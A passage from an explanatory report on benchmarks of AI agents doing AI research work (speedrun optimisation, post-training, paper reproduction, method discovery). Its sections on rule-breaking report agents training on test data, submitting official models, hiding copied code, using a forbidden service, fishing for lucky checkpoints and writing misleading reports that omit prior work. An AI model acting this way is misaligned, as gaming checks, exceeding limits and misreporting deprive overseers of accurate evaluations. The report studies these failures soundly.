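Here λ is the share of apples that the agent can reach, *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which each finds apples. The agent's spending appears only in the first term, which covers the low apples.

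In a hypothetical example, the agent can reach 20% of the apples and finds 90% of those for $1,000. The person finds 10% of all remaining apples for each $1,000.

| Money spent | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| $2,000 | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| $3,000 | 20.0% | 27.1% |

The agent's second $1,000 adds less than two percentage points. Paying for a second copy of the agent would have the same result, because both copies would look for the same apples. The expenditure horizon in this example is about $2,100.

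A laboratory that can use both an agent and a person would do best to start with the agent and switch to the person before reaching the horizon. In the example, it should switch after spending about $720 on the agent, when another dollar buys as much from either. By then the agent has picked about 16% of the apples. Paying the person to pick as many would have cost about $1,670, so the laboratory has saved about $950. METR thinks this saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds it harder to estimate. If the laboratory spends the remaining $1,280 of a $2,000 budget on the person, the two together pick about 27% of the apples, far more than either would alone.

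The model fits METR's flat agent curves, but it assumes that people pick high and low apples at the same rate. That seems wrong for the speedrun, where contestants began with simple, familiar techniques, which are probably the kind that agents find most easily. Human work may therefore use up an agent's opportunities faster than the formula implies. The model also defines a low apple as whatever an agent can find, so it cannot predict which improvements agents will find.

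Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could improve well-optimised code by as much as a professional would in about a week, according to one passage, or around a month, according to another. METR's later result for Opus 4.8 is lower than both, at $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of work at $150 an hour. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to get further, making another burst of progress before it also runs out of improvements.

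### Newer models with more left to find

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, gives some evidence on newer models. The company ran 18 models on a related speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. A step is one update of the weights, so making each step slower carries no penalty. Most of the useful changes concern the optimiser. Each of the 153 runs had eight H200 GPUs, and the agents had no internet access.

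The agents began from a tuned script that needs 3,290 steps. The human record is 2,600 steps, which was still unconfirmed when Prime Intellect published. An agent that reaches *s* steps closes (3,290 − *s*) / 690 of the gap. To claim a result, an agent had to run the training eight times and, on average, beat a target slightly stricter than the official one. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per AI model and continued the best one after about a day if it looked promising.

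| Model | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Agent time in days | Share closed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,058 | 34% | 3.4 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 | 8% |
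| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 7% | 1.6 | 7% |

The ten other models with a valid result closed between 8% and 27% of the gap. Fable 5 leads partly because it ran for much longer. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps after 24 hours, which is 8% of the gap, so the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the first day could be chance, but both were clearly ahead of GPT-5.5. Fable 5's share may be slightly too low, because Prime Intellect's stricter test added 40 steps to the starting script's official result but not to the human record. If the human record also had 40 steps added, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

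Opus 4.8 reduced the number of steps by 8% in Prime Intellect's test but the training time by only about 1.5% in METR's. The measures differ, but the difference in starting points probably matters most. Prime Intellect's agents started from a well-tuned but ordinary script, without the later inventions already in METR's script. Prime Intellect did not estimate what the human record had cost, so its results give no expenditure horizon.

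The models tended to find the same ideas, but the stronger models tested them more carefully. A weaker model might abandon an idea after one unlucky run. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, retried failed ideas after other parts of the script had changed, and removed earlier improvements that had stopped helping. When single changes no longer worked, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. These models also needed less supervision than the agents in an earlier test, in which Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times.

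None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Every technique in the winning scripts resembled something already in the research literature. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this is a limit of the models or a result of the contest, which rewards small, safe steps. Many human records, including at least three of the six that METR asked about, also adapt published ideas. But people have produced Muon over the contest's history, and the agents have produced nothing comparable.

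### A 52-fold speed-up and a 1% gain

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a far larger speed-up. The company gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, and it calls Mythos Preview superhuman at this kind of work.

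A program that runs 52 times as fast takes less than 2% of its original time, so at least 98% of that time must have been unnecessary. Record 78 of the speedrun could not have had that much room for improvement, because contestants had already removed about 97% of the original training time. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and does not represent a real-world training speed-up. It considers the comparisons between models, and between models and a person, more informative.

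The same kind of fix can produce very different speedups. On AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, an agent made one program 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python code with calls to an optimised library. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an AI system replaced some slow Python loops with faster library calls and gained about 1.2%. Cunningham and Shetty's note describes both examples, along with a third whose gain falls between them. Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on training code he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried around 700 changes, and about 20 of them together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11%.

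Anthropic's result still shows that agents have become much better at quickly fixing inefficient code, and most code is far less optimised than the speedrun's. But Anthropic gives no human result beyond the 4-fold speed-up, so the result does not show how the agent compares with a person over longer periods. Someone who took a day to make the code 4 times as fast might make it 20 or 50 times as fast in a week. Anthropic also does not report what the agent or the person cost.

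A 1% gain can also be valuable on a large enough training run. On a run of 7.2 million GPU-hours, it would save 72,000 GPU-hours, or around $200,000 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. Spending $10,000 on an agent to find that gain would be worthwhile for a laboratory, provided that the change also worked on the larger model. Muon did work on larger models, but METR's agents mostly adjusted settings to suit one small script, and the speedrun's maintainer expected such changes to be less useful for other models.

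## Training better models on a fixed compute budget

In the speedrun, contestants train a model to a set quality as fast as they can. Other tests give the agent a fixed amount of time and hardware and measure how good a model it can produce. An early one is *MLE-bench*, which OpenAI released in October 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where anyone can compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a given dataset.

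### Medals from past competitions

The agent gets a competition's description and data, trains a model, and submits predictions for examples whose answers it cannot see. A scoring program compares the result with those of the people who entered the original competition, and the agent succeeds if it would have won at least a bronze medal. The cutoff for bronze is the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 teams in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in larger ones.

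In OpenAI's first tests, the best agent ran on o1-preview with an open-source scaffold called AIDE and reached medal level in 16.9% of the competitions. By March 2026, according to Steel's *Coding agent benchmark*, an agent called Disarray had reached 77.8% overall and 90.9% on the 22 easiest competitions. Disarray combines four models from three companies.

Running all 75 competitions is expensive, so some researchers use only the 22 easiest, a subset called MLE-bench Lite. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave each model 12 hours per competition. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of the competitions, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each won medals in 72.7%, a difference of one competition. With other scaffolds, GLM-5.3 rose to 77.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 72.7%. These models are newer than Disarray's but scored lower, probably because each worked alone and had half the usual 24 hours.

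Du and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on general coding work and on other Kaggle competitions. The share of competitions in which it won a medal rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, level with Kimi K3. A high medal rate can therefore come partly from practice at this kind of contest.

A medal shows that an agent can take a modelling task from raw files to a competitive result without help. It is much weaker evidence of research ability, because the organisers have already chosen the question, prepared the data and defined the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reports that OpenAI acknowledges this. The competitions are also public, so a model's training data may include the winning solutions. OpenAI compares submissions with top solutions using a plagiarism detector, which can catch copied code but probably not ideas recalled from training.

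The people that agents are compared with also vary in skill. Kimi K3 beat the median entrant in 21 of the 22 competitions but won medals in only 16. Anyone can enter these competitions, so beating the median entrant is a much lower standard than matching the specialists in RE-Bench.

### Ten hours to post-train a small model

PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, is closer to the work of an AI laboratory. Each of its 28 tasks pairs one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with one of seven tests. The Gemma project was one of these tasks. For each task, the agent gets ten hours on one H100. It gets no starter code and can choose its own method. The developers of the base models have also released their own post-trained versions, which serve as a human baseline.

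The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official models.

| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
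| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Python problems (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average weights each test by 1 / (*s*<sub>official</sub> − *s*<sub>base</sub>), so a test counts for more if official post-training raised the score on it less. AIME and GPQA therefore count the most, each with about 24% of the total weight in version 1.2 of the benchmark, according to *RSI-Prime* (2026).

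The agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones, but much of that gain required little skill. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises their average to 18.1% without any training, which leaves the agent only 5.1 points ahead. Function calling accounts for that entire lead, because the agent's 74-point advantage on that test, weighted at about 7.5%, adds 5.5 points to the average. On the other six tests combined, the agent's training did no better than a few examples in the prompt.

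The clearest case of an agent outperforming human post-training was in function calling, which means writing a request to another program with every argument exactly right. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to a score of 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues point out that Google had to build a general assistant, while the agent could train for one test at the expense of everything else. Still, the agent had only ten GPU-hours, whereas official post-training takes thousands.

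GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 89% was far from typical. The agent averaged 30.8% on function calling across all four base models, with very large differences between runs. This is probably partly because it trained on the test questions in some runs, and those runs received the untrained model's score.

### How agents broke the rules

PostTrainBench forbids agents to train on test questions, submit a different model, or alter the scoring program. A language model checks each run, and in the later part of the evaluation it flagged 23 cases of forbidden data or models across five agents.

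Some agents made little effort to hide their cheating. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one of the Qwen models and submitted the official version instead. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training script and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot.

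GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule it had acknowledged earlier. The instructions allowed agents to use a paid OpenAI service only for scoring. After about two and a half hours, the agent noted that it was not allowed to use the service to generate training data. After about seven hours and several failed training runs, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

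Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. Eight of those flags concerned HumanEval, which may partly explain its low score on that test. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But the evidence for this is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best average, 21.6%, and no flags.

### More time and newer results

After one hour, agents reached 10% to 12% on average. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the tenth hour. Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often stopped before using even ten hours.

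The agents also tried few methods. All of the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only the Claude models used any reinforcement learning. The agents spent their effort on choosing data and adjusting settings, and several wrote many versions of the same training script.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 achieved about six months later. *ANDES* (2026) reports 33.4% for GLM-4.7, which had improved nothing with its original scaffold. The gain came from a new scaffold and a tool that identifies a model's weaknesses and generates training data to address them. PostTrainBench leaves that work to the agent, so the tool's designers deserve part of the credit.

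Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, since that mainly requires teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think matching the official models will probably take learning from stronger models, reinforcement learning, or new methods.

### Six days and a thousand GPU-hours

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about a hundred times as much compute. Ten agents, each running on a different model, started from the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model. Each had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 in model fees to train the best model it could. The agents knew that people would judge the results, but not which tests the researchers would use.

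All ten agents produced a working assistant, after a good deal of engineering. The base model hadn't been trained to end its answers, so every agent had to train it to do so. Agents ran out of memory and storage, and one training job waited in the queue for almost 31 hours. GLM-5.3 abandoned a standard training program after seven hours and wrote its own, which ran about seven times as fast.

Huang and colleagues scored each model on a scale where the base model is 0% and NVIDIA's own post-trained version is 100%. GPT-6 Astra trained the best model, which closed a median of 76% of the gap across 12 tests. The medians for the other nine agents' models ranged from 32% to 57%. The difference between the 76% and the 36% from PostTrainBench should not be read as progress by agents, because a median hides the tests on which a model does worst, and Huang and colleagues left out four tests on which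 NVIDIA's model had little or no lead. NVIDIA's model also answered with its reasoning mode switched off, which matched how most of the agents' models answer but probably made its scores easier to approach.

People also compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. NVIDIA's model came first with a rating of 1,182, and the Astra-trained model had 1,161. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. When voters had a preference, they chose the longer answer 72% of the time. After Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the two models were almost level, at 1,095 and 1,094. Whether the agent matched NVIDIA therefore depends on whether longer answers are more helpful or only look that way.

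The human ratings and the test results agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the ten models in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated.) One of the exceptions was the model that Muse Spark 1.3 trained, which had the best score in competition mathematics but came eighth with human voters. It had learned to reason at such length that it sometimes reached the limit before giving an answer.

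Agents that used more compute did not generally produce better models. GPU-hours used had a correlation of −0.21 with human rating and −0.01 with test progress. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its model answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written. Voters still preferred that model to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

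With only ten agents, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be chance. The agents also ran on different models, so the result does not show what one agent would achieve with more compute. But it suggests that many of them did not know how to use the compute they had. Engineering failures took up much of their time, and some chose between versions of their models using as few as eight prompts.

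Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own model, three more days and another 500 GPU-hours. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's in the adjusted human ratings, but the median gain in test progress was only two percentage points. The Astra-trained model reached 87%, but in a later round of direct comparisons voters preferred NVIDIA's model by 39 votes to 18.

### The best run and the typical run

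Each agent in RSI Arena trained its model only once in the first stage, so nobody knows whether Astra would close 76% of the gap again. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It took five papers that leading AI conferences had highlighted in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. An agent running on GPT-5 then had to beat the older methods that remained. The agent had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 in model fees, and could check its score at any time. It attempted each task three times.

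The agent failed to beat the best older method in 14 of the 15 runs. In the remaining run, it developed a new way of explaining a model's predictions about time series and scored 7% higher than the paper's solution. That figure averages two measures. The agent did much better than the paper on one (0.589 against 0.463) and worse on the other (0.525 against 0.602).

Each value in the table is a score divided by that of the paper's solution, so 1 means matching the human researchers. The last column is calculated from the two before it; for the average across tasks, (3 × 0.394 − 0.763) / 2 = 0.21.

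| Task | Best older method | Agent's average | Agent's best run | Average of the other two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Processing materials-science text | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Matching images and text | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
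| Average | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

The agent's best runs got about three quarters of the way to the human result, but a single run got only about half that far on average. Even the best runs averaged below 0.95, the score the agent could have gotten by submitting the older methods unchanged.

Repeating the runs would help less than a uniform success rate would suggest, because the only success came on one task and there is no evidence that the chance was above zero on the other four. If every run had a 1 in 15 chance of beating the older method, ten runs would have a 1 − (14/15)<sup>10</sup>, or about 50%, chance of at least one success. Ten runs would also be cheap, at an average of $4.31 each in model fees.

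Extra time did not help either. Scores levelled off after about nine hours, and when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent mostly retried things. Even when they told the agent the main idea of the missing method, it did not beat the older methods, which suggests that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than having one. In one run with a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, training crashed at 12:57. The agent checked the unchanged log six times that evening and decided that the output was probably just delayed.

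Models newer than GPT-5 would probably do better. In single runs with twice the time and money, GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62, still well below the older methods.

Averages over repeated runs are the better guide to what an agent will usually do. In the code repository for *MLE-bench*, OpenAI recommends at least three runs per evaluation. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser et al., 2026) ran seven agents five times on each of seven short training tasks and based its main comparison on the averages. It also reports how often each agent produced a valid result, since an average over successful runs alone would hide the failures.

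### Where a clear number helps

Across these tests, agents do best when they can improve one clear number. Function calling is a good example because a program can check every answer exactly and a few hours of fine-tuning can teach the format. Some agents in RSI Arena also found a number to improve when they received human votes. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and trained its model to write more. The median answer from the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained grew from 61 tokens (short pieces of text) to 508, and the model went from 207 rating points behind NVIDIA's model to 35 behind.

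Agents seem to need both a score they can check and a familiar technique that still raises it. Competition mathematics is as easy to score as function calling, yet the models Opus 4.6 trained reached only 5% on it. In ResearchGym, the agent could check its score at any time, but the supplied methods were already strong and its usual ideas did not improve them. On one task, Garikaparthi and colleagues found that more than 20 runs had all used the same basic approach under different names.

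Agents can improve a model in the ways they are asked to while making it worse in others. The instructions in RSI Arena did not mention safety, and three of the ten models gave more useful help with harmful requests than the base model did. In the second stage, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points relative to NVIDIA's, while its score for harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

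## Reproducing published research

In a reproduction test, an agent gets a published paper and has to reproduce its result by running the experiments. A grader can then compare the agent's number with the published one. The work still takes judgement, because papers leave out details that the agent has to work out by trial and error. For example, a paper may give a setting's value at the start of training but not how it changed later.

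People also often fail to reproduce published research. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long effort by Raff that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the original code. For their own benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing the results of 100 papers required. They could take the figure directly from only 20 of the papers and had to estimate the rest.

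The difficulty of reproducing a paper depends largely on what the agent is given. If it has the original code, it mainly has to install and run a program. If it has only the paper, it has to rebuild the method from a description. If it has only a starting point and a goal, it has to find its own method, which is much closer to original research.

### Twenty papers without their code

OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, was the first large comparison of agents and people at reproducing published research. It consists of 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, agents may search the internet but not look at the authors' code. They have 12 hours to write their own code and a script that runs all the experiments.

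OpenAI wrote the marking schemes, or rubrics, with the papers' authors. Together they contain more than 8,300 checkpoints, over 400 per paper. Each rubric divides a paper into parts and the parts into checkpoints that an agent passes or fails, and the score is a weighted average. An invented rubric for a very small paper might look like this:

| Part | Weight | Checkpoints passed | Score for the part |
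|---|---|---|---|
| Write code for the method | 3 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Run the experiments | 2 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Match the reported results | 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The total is (3 × 75% + 2 × 50% + 5 × 0%) / 10, or 32.5%, although the agent has reproduced none of the results. A PaperBench score of 21% therefore does not mean that an agent reproduced 21% of the papers. OpenAI also offers a version that grades only the code, without running it, and this cuts the cost of grading by 85%. The agent in the example would score 75% on that version.

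With OpenAI's standard scaffold, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21%, while o1 scored 13.2% and GPT-4o 4.1%. Most agents stopped early because they wrongly treated the work as finished or treated a problem as unsolvable. A second scaffold, which made agents work in small steps for the full 12 hours, raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. With 36 hours, o1 reached 26%.

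For the human baseline, OpenAI recruited eight computer science PhD students from universities such as Berkeley and Cambridge, who scored 41.4% after 48 hours. The Decoder describes the same pattern that METR found in RE-Bench. The agents wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then levelled off, while the students started slowly because they were reading the papers, but kept improving and overtook the agents. The size of the students' lead is uncertain because their score may come from fewer papers than the agents' scores. Eight people with 48 hours each could cover all 20 papers only if most of them attempted several.

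A human expert needs dozens of hours to grade one submission, so OpenAI used a language model, o3-mini, which cost $66 per paper. When compared with human grades on individual checkpoints, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and both wrongly passed and wrongly failed checkpoints lower the score. Each paper has hundreds of checkpoints, so many of these errors should cancel out unless the grader is consistently too strict or too lenient.

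*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the company Inherent Laboratories, automates more of the grading. It describes 310 tasks in which an agent must run real experiments to recreate a plot missing from a paper, without ever seeing the original. Software writes a separate rubric for each task, which makes it much easier to add papers, but the original authors no longer help decide what matters in a result.

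The models in OpenAI's original PaperBench tests are now well over a year old, and current models would almost certainly score higher. But in more recent tests, agents still fail to reproduce most papers when they have to write the code themselves.

### How much the authors' code helps

Salunkhe and colleagues tested agents on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, they chose one number for the agent to reproduce, usually from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. For a paper on adapting a model that handles both images and text, for example, the agent had to run its own experiment and reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance. Unlike in PaperBench, good code alone did not count as a reproduction.

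Each agent got the paper, links to everything the authors had released, and a fixed number of GPU-hours based on how many the experiment was expected to need. The largest allowance was 96 hours on an H100, which costs $192 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume. The agent had to install the software, fix whatever broke, and decide how to spend its GPU time.

The strongest agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reproduced 27 of the 100 results. Its success rate depended heavily on what the authors had released:

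| What the authors released | Share of conference papers | Results reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, although the data is public | 13% | 4 of 33 (12%) |

The other three agents, which ran on Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 46 results in 300 attempts, or 15%. Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the papers without code, with 5 of 33, but a lead of one paper is too small to be meaningful. Each agent tried each paper only once, so even DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 27% could be chance. Its drop from 41% to 12% on the papers without code is probably not chance, especially since all four agents did worst on those papers.

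Missing code may not fully explain that drop. Authors who don't release code may also describe their methods less carefully, and an agent would then have struggled with their papers even with the code. The table compares different papers, so it cannot separate these causes.

Salunkhe and colleagues chose similar numbers of papers for each row, although papers without code are much rarer at the conference. Weighting DeepSeek's results by each row's share of the conference's papers gives about 30% instead of 27%. Even 30% is probably too high for the conference as a whole, because the researchers favoured experiments that needed little compute and excluded any that needed more than 96 GPU-hours.

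The 41% is surprisingly low, since these papers came with everything an agent needed. On CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents also rerun released code, recent models score close to the maximum. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results its developers had confirmed were reproducible from the code, whereas agents in RECLAIM often had to make code work on different hardware with conflicting software versions. This suggests that agents can nearly always rerun code that is in working order, but still have trouble getting other people's code to that point.

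Stronger agents might do better. Salunkhe and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their simple scaffold gave no model-specific guidance. Their results are better evidence of where agents have difficulty than of what the best agents can do.

The stronger agents were much better at getting an experiment to work, but only slightly better at reaching the published number. On papers with code but no weights, the DeepSeek agent achieved at least a partial result on 22 of 33 and Muse Spark 1.2 on 23, compared with 9 for MiniMax-M2.7. Full reproduction rates varied much less, from 15% to 27% across the four agents.

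Larger grants of GPU time would have made little difference, because the agents rarely ran out. Failed attempts used 29% of their GPU time on average. On the 12 papers with the largest grants, the agents used only 6.2% of the available hours and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An agent that runs only the finished program can tell that something is wrong, but not where the error is. Most papers also report results for an older method, and reproducing those results first is an easy check. If they come out wrong, the error is probably in the data or the testing program, and there is no point in debugging the new method yet.

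At the end of each attempt, the agent gave its own verdict on whether it had reproduced the result. Salunkhe and colleagues checked these verdicts by having another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, trace every reported number to the run that produced it and, where necessary, recalculate it from saved files. An agent that copied a number from the paper scored zero. The organisers of a 2026 reproduction challenge at ICML told their grading model not to rely on the agents' own assessments, and they rechecked every claim that a paper's result was false.

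Three people also graded the attempts without seeing the model's scores. Their judgments of which results the agents had reproduced matched the model's with an F1 score of 0.82. The model counted 73 reproductions. If the people also counted 73, about 60 would be on both lists, and each list would have 13 that the other lacked. In that case, the overall success rate of 18% is about right, but the verdict on any one paper is less certain. Only one person graded each attempt, so the comparison does not measure how often two people would have disagreed.

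### The same task with and without a description

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, published in June 2025 by researchers from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, tests how much a description helps an agent by keeping the task the same and changing only what the agent is told. It uses 21 early records from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agent gets the program behind one record and has to match the speed of the next. The records gave 19 tasks rather than 20, because the researchers left out one step that came entirely from a software update.

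In some runs the agent got no hints. In others it got pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a description in ordinary language, a short text written like a research paper, or a combination of these. A language model drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (*t*<sub>old</sub> − *t*<sub>agent</sub>) / (*t*<sub>old</sub> − *t*<sub>new</sub>)

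Here *t*<sub>old</sub> and *t*<sub>new</sub> are the training times of the two records, and *t*<sub>agent</sub> is the agent's time. If one record took 300 seconds and the next 240, an agent that reached 285 seconds would have recovered 15 of the 60 seconds, or 25%.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent could try 20 versions of the program and run each one for up to an hour. Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average, even though any improvement counted, including ones the contestants had never thought of. Hints raised the scores, which shows that the agents had partly lacked ideas. Even with detailed hints, though, they had trouble matching the human records, so they also had difficulty turning a description into a working program.

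Later records tended to be harder to match. With some models and hints, programs more similar to the human solution recovered more of the speed-up, but similarity explained at most 27% of the variation in scores. One mistake can make a program run slowly even if it contains nearly all of the right changes.

The researchers also compared several ways of using the 20 tries. Making 20 separate changes to the original program generally worked at least as well as building on earlier versions. The agents in RE-Bench also did best with many short attempts. Both results suggest that agents of that time learned little from their earlier work on a problem. This is a serious weakness in reproduction, where people make much of their progress by finding out what went wrong.

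### Looking for a method that nobody has described

The agents in the speedrun test worked for about ten hours on average on a program that took minutes to run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports on a much larger test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Two agents, running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method. That is 300 times what Rank and colleagues gave their agents to post-train a single model, and would cost $7,500 to $9,000 at usual rental prices.

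The agents had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Any method with a similar gain would have counted, even if it differed from SDPO. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training, and the agents had no internet access.

Neither came close. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the scores after similar training times and counted only the parts of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. For example, if SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's method would have raised it to 51.5. Even this small gain seems to have come from existing methods that the agent had access to.

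Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the agent claimed one. It had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from chance differences between them. Its notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). GPT-5.6 Sol did the same. The transcripts show both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores, so Epoch AI did not count the resulting gains.

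The agents' reports were also misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both explained their supposedly new techniques in detail, although the techniques did very little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work they had used. A reader who relied on the reports would have believed that both projects had succeeded. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the benefit of using one.

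Epoch AI later ran the test with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their task was mainly to rebuild a method they already knew. Astra got the highest score of all by starting from a partial version of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. It did not mention SDPO when describing its method, although it had searched for that name in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments.

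In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the agent still did not match SDPO's result. Lack of an idea therefore cannot fully explain the original failures. The agents also struggled to implement an idea they knew or could read about, as in the speedrun test, even though they were more than a year newer than the models in that test.

Across these tests, agents do worse when they have less to work from. The same DeepSeek agent reproduced 41% of results when it had code, data and weights, but 12% when it had no code. In the speedrun test, the same agents did worse without a description. The sizes of these drops are hard to compare because RECLAIM counts papers, while the speedrun test measures a share of an improvement. Fable 5 failed even when it had the paper, which suggests that finding a method and rebuilding one are more alike than they seem, since both take many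 rounds of experiments and careful reading of the results.

Epoch AI's test sets a very high standard for finding a method. SDPO is a published success, and teams seldom publish a paper about an idea that fails after 3,000 GPU-hours of work. Many human attempts with the same resources would probably also end well below SDPO's gain. The test covers only one method, so the agents might do better or worse on another. Owen and Bye expect to repeat it with more methods, and they say that recent models score far higher than models from a year earlier would have.

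## Measuring performance by the length of task an agent can complete

Some tests of research engineering count medals, while others count reproduced papers or measure how much of a gap an agent closes, and these results can't be converted into one another. METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on a single scale by using the time each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time.

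The hours describe a task's difficulty, and the agent may need far less time to complete it. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write and revise in stages.

### From human times to a horizon

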